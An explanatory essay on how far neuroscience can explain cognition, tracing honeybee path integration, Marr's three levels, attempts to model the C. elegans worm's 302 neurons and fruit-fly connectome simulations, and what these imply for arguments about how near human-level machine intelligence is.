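# Can human-like cognition be fully explained, and what do animal brains say about how near human-level machine intelligence is?

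## What would it mean to explain human-like cognition, and why start with animals?

Cognition includes perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning and using language. The human brain does all this with about 86 billion nerve cells. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do nearly every intellectual task a person can. Researchers disagree about how soon such a machine will exist, and both sides cite animals as evidence. Some note that nobody can yet explain even a worm's few hundred nerve cells, and conclude that human-level machines are a long way off. Others believe that machines already do what small animals do and that the human brain is mostly a bigger animal brain, so they think human-level machines are close.

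Animals are also easier to experiment on. Researchers can record from the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice, and alter them genetically, in ways that are not allowed in people. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, notes that ethical and technical limits restrict single-cell recordings in humans to hundreds of neurons at a time, which is close to zero per cent of the brain. If any nervous system can be fully explained, the first will probably be a small one.

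### Terms and sizes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. This map alone does not show neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, often without a direct synapse.

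A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that simulating a human-scale brain takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Researchers used to count neurons by slicing a brain and counting section by section. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) describes a quicker method, in which researchers blend the tissue to free the cell nuclei and then count those. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed the method in 2005, and a group in Arizona adapted it to insects. Counts matter because brain size doesn't reliably indicate how many neurons a brain has. The brain of the sea hare, a giant sea slug, is much bigger than an entire fruit fly, yet it has only 18,000 neurons.

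| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,200 | Schons for neurons; Zanichelli and colleagues for synapses |
| Fruit fly (adult brain) | about 140,000 | about 50 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no complete map | round figure in common use |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | Zanichelli and colleagues |
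| Human | about 86 billion | no settled count | Zanichelli and colleagues |

If the mouse synapse density held throughout a brain of 420 to 460 mm³, the brain would contain a little over 200 billion synapses, or roughly 3,000 per neuron. The fly has about 350 per neuron and the worm about 20, so the number of synapses grows much faster than the number of neurons. These counts alone don't show how the animals' abilities differ.

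### Four achievements that pass for understanding

Someone who says that science does or does not understand a brain may be talking about predicting what the animal will do, copying its brain, building something else that is equally capable, or explaining how the animal does it. A honeybee finding her way between hive and food shows how much these differ.

Honeybees forage up to several kilometres from the hive and fly back almost straight, even after a winding journey out. They rely partly on path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances flown. Errors build up in the total, so the bee depends more on remembered views as it nears home.

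We can predict where a bee will fly without knowing how her neurons guide her. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a bee to visit a feeder, caught her when she was ready to fly there, and carried her in a dark box to another part of her home range. When released, she flew the direction and distance that would have taken her from the hive to the feeder, and only then began to search. Anyone who knows the positions of the hive, feeder and release point can predict where she will start searching. Predictions can be even more precise for a bee whose past flights are known. In 2026 a University of Freiburg team fitted honeybees with small reflectors and tracked their flights to familiar places. Even where a bee's flights varied most, they strayed from her personal route by only a few degrees, according to a statement carried by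 the science news service idw.

Copying a brain, or brain emulation, means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity and behaviour from its measured parts. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its inner workings. Nobody has emulated a honeybee's brain, but suppose a laboratory mapped every neuron and synapse in one, measured how the cells respond, and ran the result on a computer. The laboratory would have a working bee brain but might still not know why it works, just as a person can copy a program without being able to read its code.

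Such a copy might not be useful for navigation or forecasting either. Schons describes a model with as many neurons as the human brain that took about ten hours on some 14,000 processors to simulate five minutes of brain activity. A copy of a bee's brain that ran this slowly could not steer anything home, and the living bee would meanwhile have learned landmarks that the copy lacked.

Engineers have gone some way towards building a navigator without a full explanation. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) made a small drone that begins with a short flight around its starting point, collecting all-round images. A neural network learns to turn each image into a direction and distance home. The drone can then travel far beyond the learned area and return by path integration, using the network to correct the accumulated error.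 It ended within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres and on 70 per cent of flights of 200 to 600 metres in wind. The networks took up 3.4 and 42 kilobytes.

One of the drone's developers says in TU Delft's *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate* that what bees learn for their visual memory, and how, is "still not fully understood". The team filled this gap with engineering. The drone measures its height with a laser and its turns with a gyroscope, and a method closer to the insect brain did less well in their comparison. The team did borrow the learning flight and the division of labour between path integration and visual memory from bees. The drone can do only part of what a bee can, and over shorter distances.

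Explanation has gone furthest for path integration. Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, recorded from single neurons and found that the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, is where compass cells, which respond to the pattern of polarised light in the sky, converge with cells that signal speed. They then used electron microscopy to identify cells that could keep the running total, and proposed a complete circuit for integrating the path and steering home.

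Ou and colleagues call path integration well understood "even to the neuronal level". That slightly overstates the evidence, because the integrator cells were only candidates and the circuit was a proposal. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of fruit-fly wiring, cites about twenty papers with models of path integration, which disagree even on whether the insect stores the way home relative to the outside world or to its own body. Still, the proposal is the right kind of explanation, and researchers reached it without copying a bee's brain or building a machine as capable as a bee. It also doesn't predict where a particular bee will fly tomorrow, since that depends on what the bee remembers.

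### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) set out what an explanation has to contain in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, and most later discussion starts from his answer. He held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

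The top level is the computational theory of what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register, for example, adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level, representation and algorithm, is how the device represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, such as decimal digits and carrying. The lowest level is the hardware. The same procedure can run in transistors or in a child's head, so knowing one level does not settle the others.

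The bee's path integration fits this scheme well. She computes a home vector, the straight line back to the hive. If v(t) is her velocity at time t, her position after flying for time T is the sum of all her small movements, P = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt, and the home vector is −P. A bee that has flown 300 metres east and then 400 metres north is 500 metres from the hive, in a direction she could not have worked out from either leg alone. Computing this sum is appropriate because it gives the direct way back however much she wandered.

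*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes the procedure step by step, using the circuit of Stone and colleagues. One group of neurons represents the current heading as a wave of activity across eight compartments, each standing for a compass direction 45 degrees from the next. Another group accumulates a speed signal modulated by the heading signal, so each cell's total depends on how far the bee has travelled along that cell's direction. The stored totals also form a wave, whose height represents the distance home and whose peak position represents the direction. This format is convenient because adding two such waves cell by cell gives the wave for the sum of the two vectors. To steer, the circuit compares the stored direction with the current heading and produces a turn that reduces the difference.

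At the level of tissue, the heading cells are a type anatomists call TB1, and the accumulating cells are a type called CPU4. An explanation this detailed can be tested in new ways. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, showed that small, hypothetical additions to the circuit would let an insect store routes to food and take shortcuts between them. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bees have neurons with the anatomy such a memory requires, about 15 to 20 in each half of a bumblebee's brain. This supports the model, but matching anatomy does not yet prove that the cells store the routes.

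Marr thought the computational level was the most important and the one neuroscience most neglected. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only in light of aerodynamics. *Marr's three levels*, a re-evaluation in *Minds and Machines*, objects that the word "level" mixes two different shifts, one from coarse to fine detail and another from a part to its role in the whole. Peebles and Cooper (2015), in *Thirty years after Marr's vision*, observe that researchers working up from neurons and those working down from ideal computations have both tended to neglect the algorithm in the middle. Neither criticism removes the need to explain what a brain computes, how it computes it, and what physical parts carry out the computation.

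### How complete is complete?

Even an account that covers all three levels may cover very little of an animal. Marr's own main example was the housefly, whose visual flight control Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen had studied for 14 years. On their account, about five separate, rigid systems handle most of this control. One of them turns the fly towards a small moving target, using only the target's angle in the visual field and the speed at which that angle changes. The equations account for the fly's mistakes as well as its successes. Its built-in settings suit another fly a few inches away, so it will also chase a distant elephant and fail to intercept it. Marr estimated that the whole account covered "probably about 60%" of fly vision. The equations described the behaviour accurately but gave only a lower limit on the complexity of the underlying wiring.

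A complete explanation of a mind, then, describes what it computes, by what procedure and in what tissue, well enough to predict the effects of new interventions. Fitting what researchers have already seen is not enough. For the bee, a complete explanation would let researchers predict how her flight changes when they silence a group of cells that nobody has silenced before.

The definition leaves open how much the account has to cover. The most modest aim is a general theory of one ability, such as how insects integrate a path or how people learn a language. Such a theory can be right without describing any one brain in detail. A more demanding aim is to explain everything a species can do, including how its abilities work together. The most demanding is to explain one individual fully, such as a bee with her remembered routes or a person with a particular childhood and vocabulary. A general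 theory might explain how human memory works but not why one woman remembers her first teacher's name. Whether a complete explanation of human cognition is realistic depends a good deal on which of these aims is meant.

### Two opposed arguments

The argument from the worm starts with a failure to explain. Schons gives a sceptic's version about brain emulation, in which larger brains look hopeless because there is "still no convincing digital worm", even though the worm's wiring diagram has existed since 1986. Extending the argument to human-level machines in general requires a further premise, the fourth one here, about what builders need to know.

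1. Science cannot yet explain how the worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour, although it has had their wiring diagram for decades.
2. The human brain has more than 280 million times as many neurons and is far harder to explain.
3. So an explanation of human cognition is far off.
4. Nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence without first explaining human cognition.
5. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is far off.

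The argument from scale starts with something engineers have built. Scale here means the size of a system, measured by neurons and synapses in a brain, or by parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), data and computation in a machine. Architecture, by contrast, means how a system's parts are arranged and what learning rules and built-in structure it has, regardless of its size.

1. Machines already match small animals in what those animals can do.
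2. The human brain is mostly a larger version of an animal's brain, with much the same architecture.
3. So the rest of the way from small animals to people is mainly a matter of scale.
4. Engineers are increasing the scale of machines quickly, and added scale will do for machines what it did for brains.
5. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is near.

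## Can science explain the worm's 302 neurons?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, which it uses to find food, mate, escape danger and learn to associate certain temperatures with food. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it as a laboratory animal because it was small and simple, and his group at Cambridge set out to map its whole nervous system.

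In the 1970s researchers preserved worms, cut them into thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* (2012). They followed each nerve fibre from slice to slice to work out which neurons connect to which. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map in 1986. It was pieced together from five different worms, according to a history of worm simulation in the magazine Asterisk (2025). More than 20 years later Dmitri Chklovskii's group published a fuller version. Scott Emmons's group then spent about three years mapping the tail of the male, which has 81 more neurons than the hermaphrodite. Other teams have since published maps of both sexes (2019) and of worms at different ages (2021).

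The map has helped to explain some behaviour. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, wanted to know why a worm wriggles backwards when poked on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. He predicted from the wiring and earlier results that one set of neurons drives forward movement and another backward movement, and confirmed this by destroying those neurons with a laser. A complete explanation should allow correct predictions about new interventions, but this one covered a single reflex. The neuroscientist Anthony Movshon was referring to the whole animal when he said that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed, saying that her experiments always start from the wiring diagram. They may both be right, since a map can help scientists choose good experiments without explaining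 how the animal works.

### What the wiring map leaves out

The map doesn't reliably show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. If this is unknown for just 20 connections, the same wiring allows 2²⁰, or more than a million, different circuits. The genes active in a neuron give clues about its chemical messengers, but these clues can mislead. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but in fact excites it (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). The number of synapses is also only a rough guide to the strength of a connection.

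The map also doesn't show how each neuron responds to its input. Many neurons in larger animals signal in spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, but worm neurons typically give graded responses. A modeller therefore needs to know how much each cell responds to a given input. For decades the only way to find out was patch clamping, placing an electrode on each cell by hand. Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at a time.

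Neurons can also communicate without a synapse between them. One neuron releases neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid until they meet a cell with a matching receptor.

The same wiring can also work differently as the animal's state changes. Crabs and lobsters have a group of about 30 neurons that drives two rhythms in the stomach, and certain neuromodulators can switch a neuron from one rhythm to the other. Something similar happens when a worm steers by smell. *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Kramer, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces this steering to a sequence of activity in ten neurons. The activity of one, SAA, predicted which way the worm would turn. According to an account carried by SoylentNews, once the worm starts to reverse, a neuron called RIM releases the neuromodulator tyramine, which lets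 other neurons change their activity and carry out the turn. Removing RIM's tyramine largely disrupted both the steering and the sequence.

A fuller map would therefore need several layers. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) models the worm's working network as a changing mix of electrical, synaptic, monoamine (such as dopamine), peptide and hormonal signals. The analysis reduces each of five networks to a few dominant feedback loops. Some match known circuits, and others are candidates for future experiments.

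### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues directly measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons each carried a protein that activates the cell when lit, an indicator that glows brighter when the cell is active, and coloured labels that help identify it. They held each worm still but awake and stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while recording the others. They moved to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

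In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the possible pairs in the head, by stimulating one neuron and recording the other. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Some of the other 94 per cent may also be connected, because many were too variable to classify. The second neuron could respond in one trial and not in the next, and even the sign of its response sometimes changed.

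To find out what the wiring alone would predict, the team simulated the network, using synapse counts for the strengths and gene activity for the signs. They needed a simulation because a signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes. It was partly right, in that pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly in real worms. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with R², which compares the errors of a prediction with the errors from simply guessing the average:

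R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average every time scores 0. The simulation scored below 0.

The team then used a computer to find the best sign and strength for each wired connection, without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor, which suggested that the wiring diagram was missing some connections as well as the signs and strengths of those it included. They also tested 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides and monoamines outside synapses. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, signals travelled in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely without synapses.

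A neuron called RID shows how much a map of the wiring can leave out. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. Some of these peptide signals took less than a second. Researchers had mostly studied peptides as slow adjusters of a neuron's sensitivity, but here they seemed to act much like ordinary synaptic messengers.

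The engineered worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may not be quite normal either. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the disagreement. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, cite another analysis which found that physical connections do capture causal relationships. But some of the mismatch is visible without the simulation, since many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no response. The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting how the activity of neurons rises and falls together in undisturbed worms.

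### What the models reproduce

Modellers have to fill these gaps to build a working model, and they have usually done so by fitting. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real connections, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. A model tuned this way can behave correctly even if its connections don't work like the real worm's.

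OpenWorm, an open collaboration that took shape in 2011, develops modular software for studying how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014). A later overview by Sarma and colleagues (2018) describes a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel, joined to a framework for modelling the neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes these earlier simulations as largely open-loop, meaning that the simulated neurons drove the body but received little information back from it. In 2015 Stephen Larson, one of the founders, said the project was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to its goal. Asterisk reports no substantial progress towards a realistic whole-brain simulation since then, and attributes this to a lack of data.

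In December 2024, a Peking University team published BAAIWorm, a simulation in which the worm's brain, body and environment affect one another. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* models 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. The model began with realistic cell shapes and wiring, but its activity became realistic only after the team tuned it to match recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated body has 96 muscles and runs in real time at 30 frames a second. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real one does. *Mechanistic bridges* classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system.

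Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model's internal workings are right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) made a simulated fly walk realistically under the control of a worm's connectome by training a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) tested whether the worm's wiring helps an artificial network perform standard tasks. Networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better, so if a network with worm wiring performs well, the wiring may not be the reason. This doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant to the worm, because the tasks weren't ones that a worm faces and the results depended heavily on the set-up.

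Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn from recorded activity. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, pooled eight sets of recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict each neuron's activity about two-thirds of a second ahead. A simple linear model had an error of 0.03533, almost the same as the 0.03541 they got by assuming that nothing would change. Only recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier moments, did clearly better. The error fell steadily as the team added data, but none of the networks could predict activity far ahead. The test was also fairly lenient, because the networks trained on the first half of each recording and predicted the second half, so they were never tested on a new worm.

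Morrison and Young tried to explain a smaller part of the system. A worm crawls forwards, reverses at seemingly random moments and sets off again, and they modelled 15 neurons that help to control these switches. The activity xᵢ of neuron i changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

Here τ sets the speed of change. The term fᵢ is the neuron's own tendency to settle at either low or high activity. The W term represents gap junctions, direct electrical links that pull the activity of connected neurons together, and β scales their effect. The A term represents chemical synapses, with positive values for excitation and negative values for inhibition. A neuron affects others through these synapses only when its own activity is above zero. The connectome supplied the W values and showed which A values should be zero. The researchers had to estimate the remaining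 A values from 22 recordings.

The model switches irregularly between forward and reverse, as real worms do, while some earlier models settled into a fixed rhythm. But it needs the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input. It may explain how its 15 neurons turn that input into a decision to reverse, but not where the input comes from, and it leaves out the signals the 15 send back.

None of these models copies an individual worm. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a good test for such a copy. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scan them and check whether each simulated worm kept what its original had learned. Passing the test would require reading learned connection strengths from a particular animal, which nobody could do when the post appeared.

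### A plan to build the worm from its parts

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that existing measurements can't simply be added together. The data sets are too small, and the wiring, gene activity and neural activity come from different worms. They plan to collect all three from the same animal, and to do this for many animals.

Researchers would first stimulate neurons in a living worm, singly and in groups, and record how the rest respond. They would then preserve the worm and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to reveal finer detail under a microscope. With enough worms, they could learn how a neuron's molecules determine its response. A model based on these measurements would have to predict the results of experiments that were not used to build it. For example, researchers might remove an ion channel, a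 pore that carries electrical current across a neuron's membrane, from the simulated worm, then edit the same channel out of a real worm and compare the two.

This would come closer to a complete explanation than matching a worm's movements would, but so far it is only a proposal. In December 2025, *Carboncopies Connect*, the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reported that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The 2026 studies of turning and of dominant feedback loops each explain part of how the worm works.

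### From the worm to human-level machines

Conditions for simulating a nervous system are unlikely to get much better than they are in the worm, which is transparent and almost clonal, has few neurons, and had its wiring diagram mapped decades ago. People close to the work expected quick success. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project at MIT to stimulate and record the neurons of living worms, gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8 per cent chance by January 2020. No such simulation existed by 2020, an outcome he had given a 1 in 500 chance. If well-informed people were this wrong about 302 neurons, their confidence about the 86 billion in the human brain should count for little.

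Cogburn and Cogburn go further in *The Simulation That Failed*, arguing that copying the worm's wiring could never be enough because its neurons depend on its development, body and surroundings. If we can't simulate a worm, they argue, we can't simulate a person. They add that we can't build an equally intelligent machine either, because emotion and the body are essential to human intelligence. But the fact that nobody has simulated a worm doesn't show that nobody can. Their argument also assumes that a machine would have to reproduce human biology to match human intelligence, which is a separate question from whether anyone can simulate a worm.

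They also overstate how favourable a case the worm is. Their essay says that every hermaphrodite has the same neural layout, with no individual variation and no hidden variables. The layout is very regular, but Randi and colleagues found that responses varied between animals, and some synapses on the routes out of RID appear in only one of four mapped worms. Hidden variables help explain the failure, but human brains have them too, so anyone hoping to simulate one faces the same difficulty.

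Defenders of worm simulation point out that hardly anyone was working on it. Dalrymple left his project in 2012 and later wrote that he wouldn't have had to cancel it if he'd had $1 million in seed money. OpenWorm was a loose group of academics. Because so few people tried, "ten years without progress" is weaker evidence of difficulty than it sounds. But money might not have been enough. The Human Brain Project received about €1 billion from the European Union from 2013 and still missed its goals, though these were vaguer and far more ambitious than simulating a worm.

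There is better evidence that the modellers lacked data. The bright calcium indicators that made whole-brain recording practical arrived between 2013 and 2015, after Dalrymple had left, and the signal-propagation atlas followed only in 2023. Simeon and colleagues found that models improved steadily with more recordings, which also suggests that a shortage of data was holding the models back. The Asterisk writer makes this case most fully and believes a simulation is now possible. However, he is building one himself, and Dalrymple was just as hopeful in 2011.

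Missing data can't be the only obstacle, though. Even when Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs of the known wires to their measurements, the wires didn't account for the responses. Researchers had to learn that peptides can carry fast signals before they could know which data to collect. The Carboncopies Foundation now considers building and validating models a bigger obstacle than collecting data. It has a stake in that view because it runs a project to validate brain models, but researchers do have too few tests that could distinguish a correct model from one merely tuned to fit the data.

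A worm's neuron may also do more than a typical neuron in a mammal. Most types of worm neuron have just two cells, one left and one right, so one cell often has several jobs. AVJ, for example, seems to help with egg-laying and with forward and backward movement, while a mammal can have thousands of similar cells for a single task. Randi and colleagues add that drifting peptides may suit a body as small as the worm's and be slower or weaker in a large brain. If so, explaining a human brain need not be 280 million times as hard as explaining a worm's, because researchers could often treat many similar cells as a group. But mammals have neuropeptides too, even in the cortex, and many of their neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory messengers. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how hard a brain is to explain, and the human brain could be easier or harder than its size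 suggests.

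## Do maps and simulations of fly and mouse brains explain behaviour?

A simple computer model based on the fruit fly's wiring has matched the results of well over a hundred experiments, while similar models of the worm *C. elegans* have predicted its signals poorly. This is surprising because the fly's brain ought to be far harder to explain. The fly has more than 450 times as many neurons as the worm, and it walks, flies, courts, fights and remembers.

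### Mapping a whole fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fly's brain. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and people then corrected its mistakes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, estimates that correcting the first version took 33 person-years. The map stopped at the neck. The neurons that drive the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers could not follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

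Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which *Cell* published in September 2026. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and correcting the tracing took about 44 person-years. The map contains 166,691 neurons, which the team sorted into 11,691 types by shape and connections. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google, which helped make the map, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

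The map includes almost all the neurons but is missing many of the connections between them. Only about 40 per cent of the detected connections have an identified neuron on both sides. In most of the others, the receiving side is a fragment that nobody has yet attached to a cell.

Fly brains are very alike. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to types in earlier fly maps, so a finding from one fly usually carries over to another. They found 7,205 neuron types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 found only in males and 69 only in females. Most of the differences are in the higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor cells are largely the same. These differences give researchers places to look for the causes of male courtship and aggression.

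The map can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. Two types of neuron, DNb07 and DNp63, carry smell and visual information towards the same muscles, and the first inhibits the second. Berg and colleagues suspect that the two types work against each other. Testing this will require switching them on and off in a living fly.

### A model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working simulation of 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if the total gets high enough. For neuron i,

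dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and gᵢ is the input the neuron has recently received. With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value, V_rest (−52 millivolts). T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly this happens, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

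When another neuron j fires, gᵢ changes, after a short delay, by

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is positive if j excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the signs from the work of other researchers, who had used software to predict each neuron's chemical messenger from the microscope images. Under these equations, a resting neuron fires if a single volley reaches it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. Fewer synapses are enough if several volleys arrive close together.

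The team adjusted only one number in the model, the 0.275. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest section of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Everything else in the model came from the map or from earlier measurements and models.

In each simulated experiment, the researchers made a few sensory neurons fire and watched the activity spread. They could then switch any other neuron on or off and see whether MN9 still fired. To test the predictions, they engineered real flies so that light could activate or silence chosen neurons, and watched whether the proboscis came out. They also tested whether the wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection strengths in the simulation. The sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths,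 but in only 1 out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with the experiments. An announcement of a later project, quoted in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, says that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure may come from one part of the paper, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and was right about 91 of them. In total, it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

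This part of the test was fairly easy, because most of the neuron types do not extend the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 per cent. The model did better than that, but it missed 4 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis. On the 58 predictions outside this screen, its accuracy was 84 per cent. Some of the paper's comparisons are also with experiments that members of the team had already published, so not all of them were predictions made in advance.

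The model's most impressive predictions were not obvious from earlier work or from the direct connections between neurons. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress extension of the proboscis, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions were right. The model also predicted that certain touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would not activate a grooming neuron, even though they connect directly to it through 78 synapses. Recordings confirmed this too. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the signal, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

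Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and the researchers suspect that it works by quietening another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so Phantom has nothing to quieten. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding but had little effect in the model. When the team disrupted Usnea's ability to make neuropeptides, flies behaved much as if the whole neuron had been silenced. The model has no neuropeptides, hunger, learning or electrical connections between cells. Its results also depend on some of its assumptions. If the model treats glutamate as exciting neurons instead of inhibiting them, for example, it no longer predicts that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

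The 91 per cent does not show that wiring explains a fly much better than a worm, because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues tested whether the worm's wiring could predict how strongly one neuron responds to another, across thousands of pairs. In most of the fly tests, the model only had to predict whether a neuron or a movement would switch on, in two circuits that researchers already knew well. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Still, it predicted the effects of new interventions, which a complete explanation has to do. It did so for feeding and antennal grooming in a brain far larger than the worm's, so the number of neurons does not account for the difference between the fly and worm results.

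### A brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the fly as a combination of parts that other groups had already published.

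| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Central brain | The model of Shiu and colleagues, based on measured wiring |
| Vision | A separate model that combines measured wiring with training on a visual task |
| Body | A published simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate the walking of real flies |
| Links between senses, brain and body | A few known neurons, with the strength of their effects chosen by hand |

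Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands such as "turn", "go faster" or "groom". A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon uses only a handful. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. Eon calls the visual part "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

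So the brain model helps determine when the fly feeds or grooms, but the trained controllers determine how its legs move. Philip Shiu, who led the *Nature* study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus went further and said any random network connected to the same body this way might produce a walking fly.

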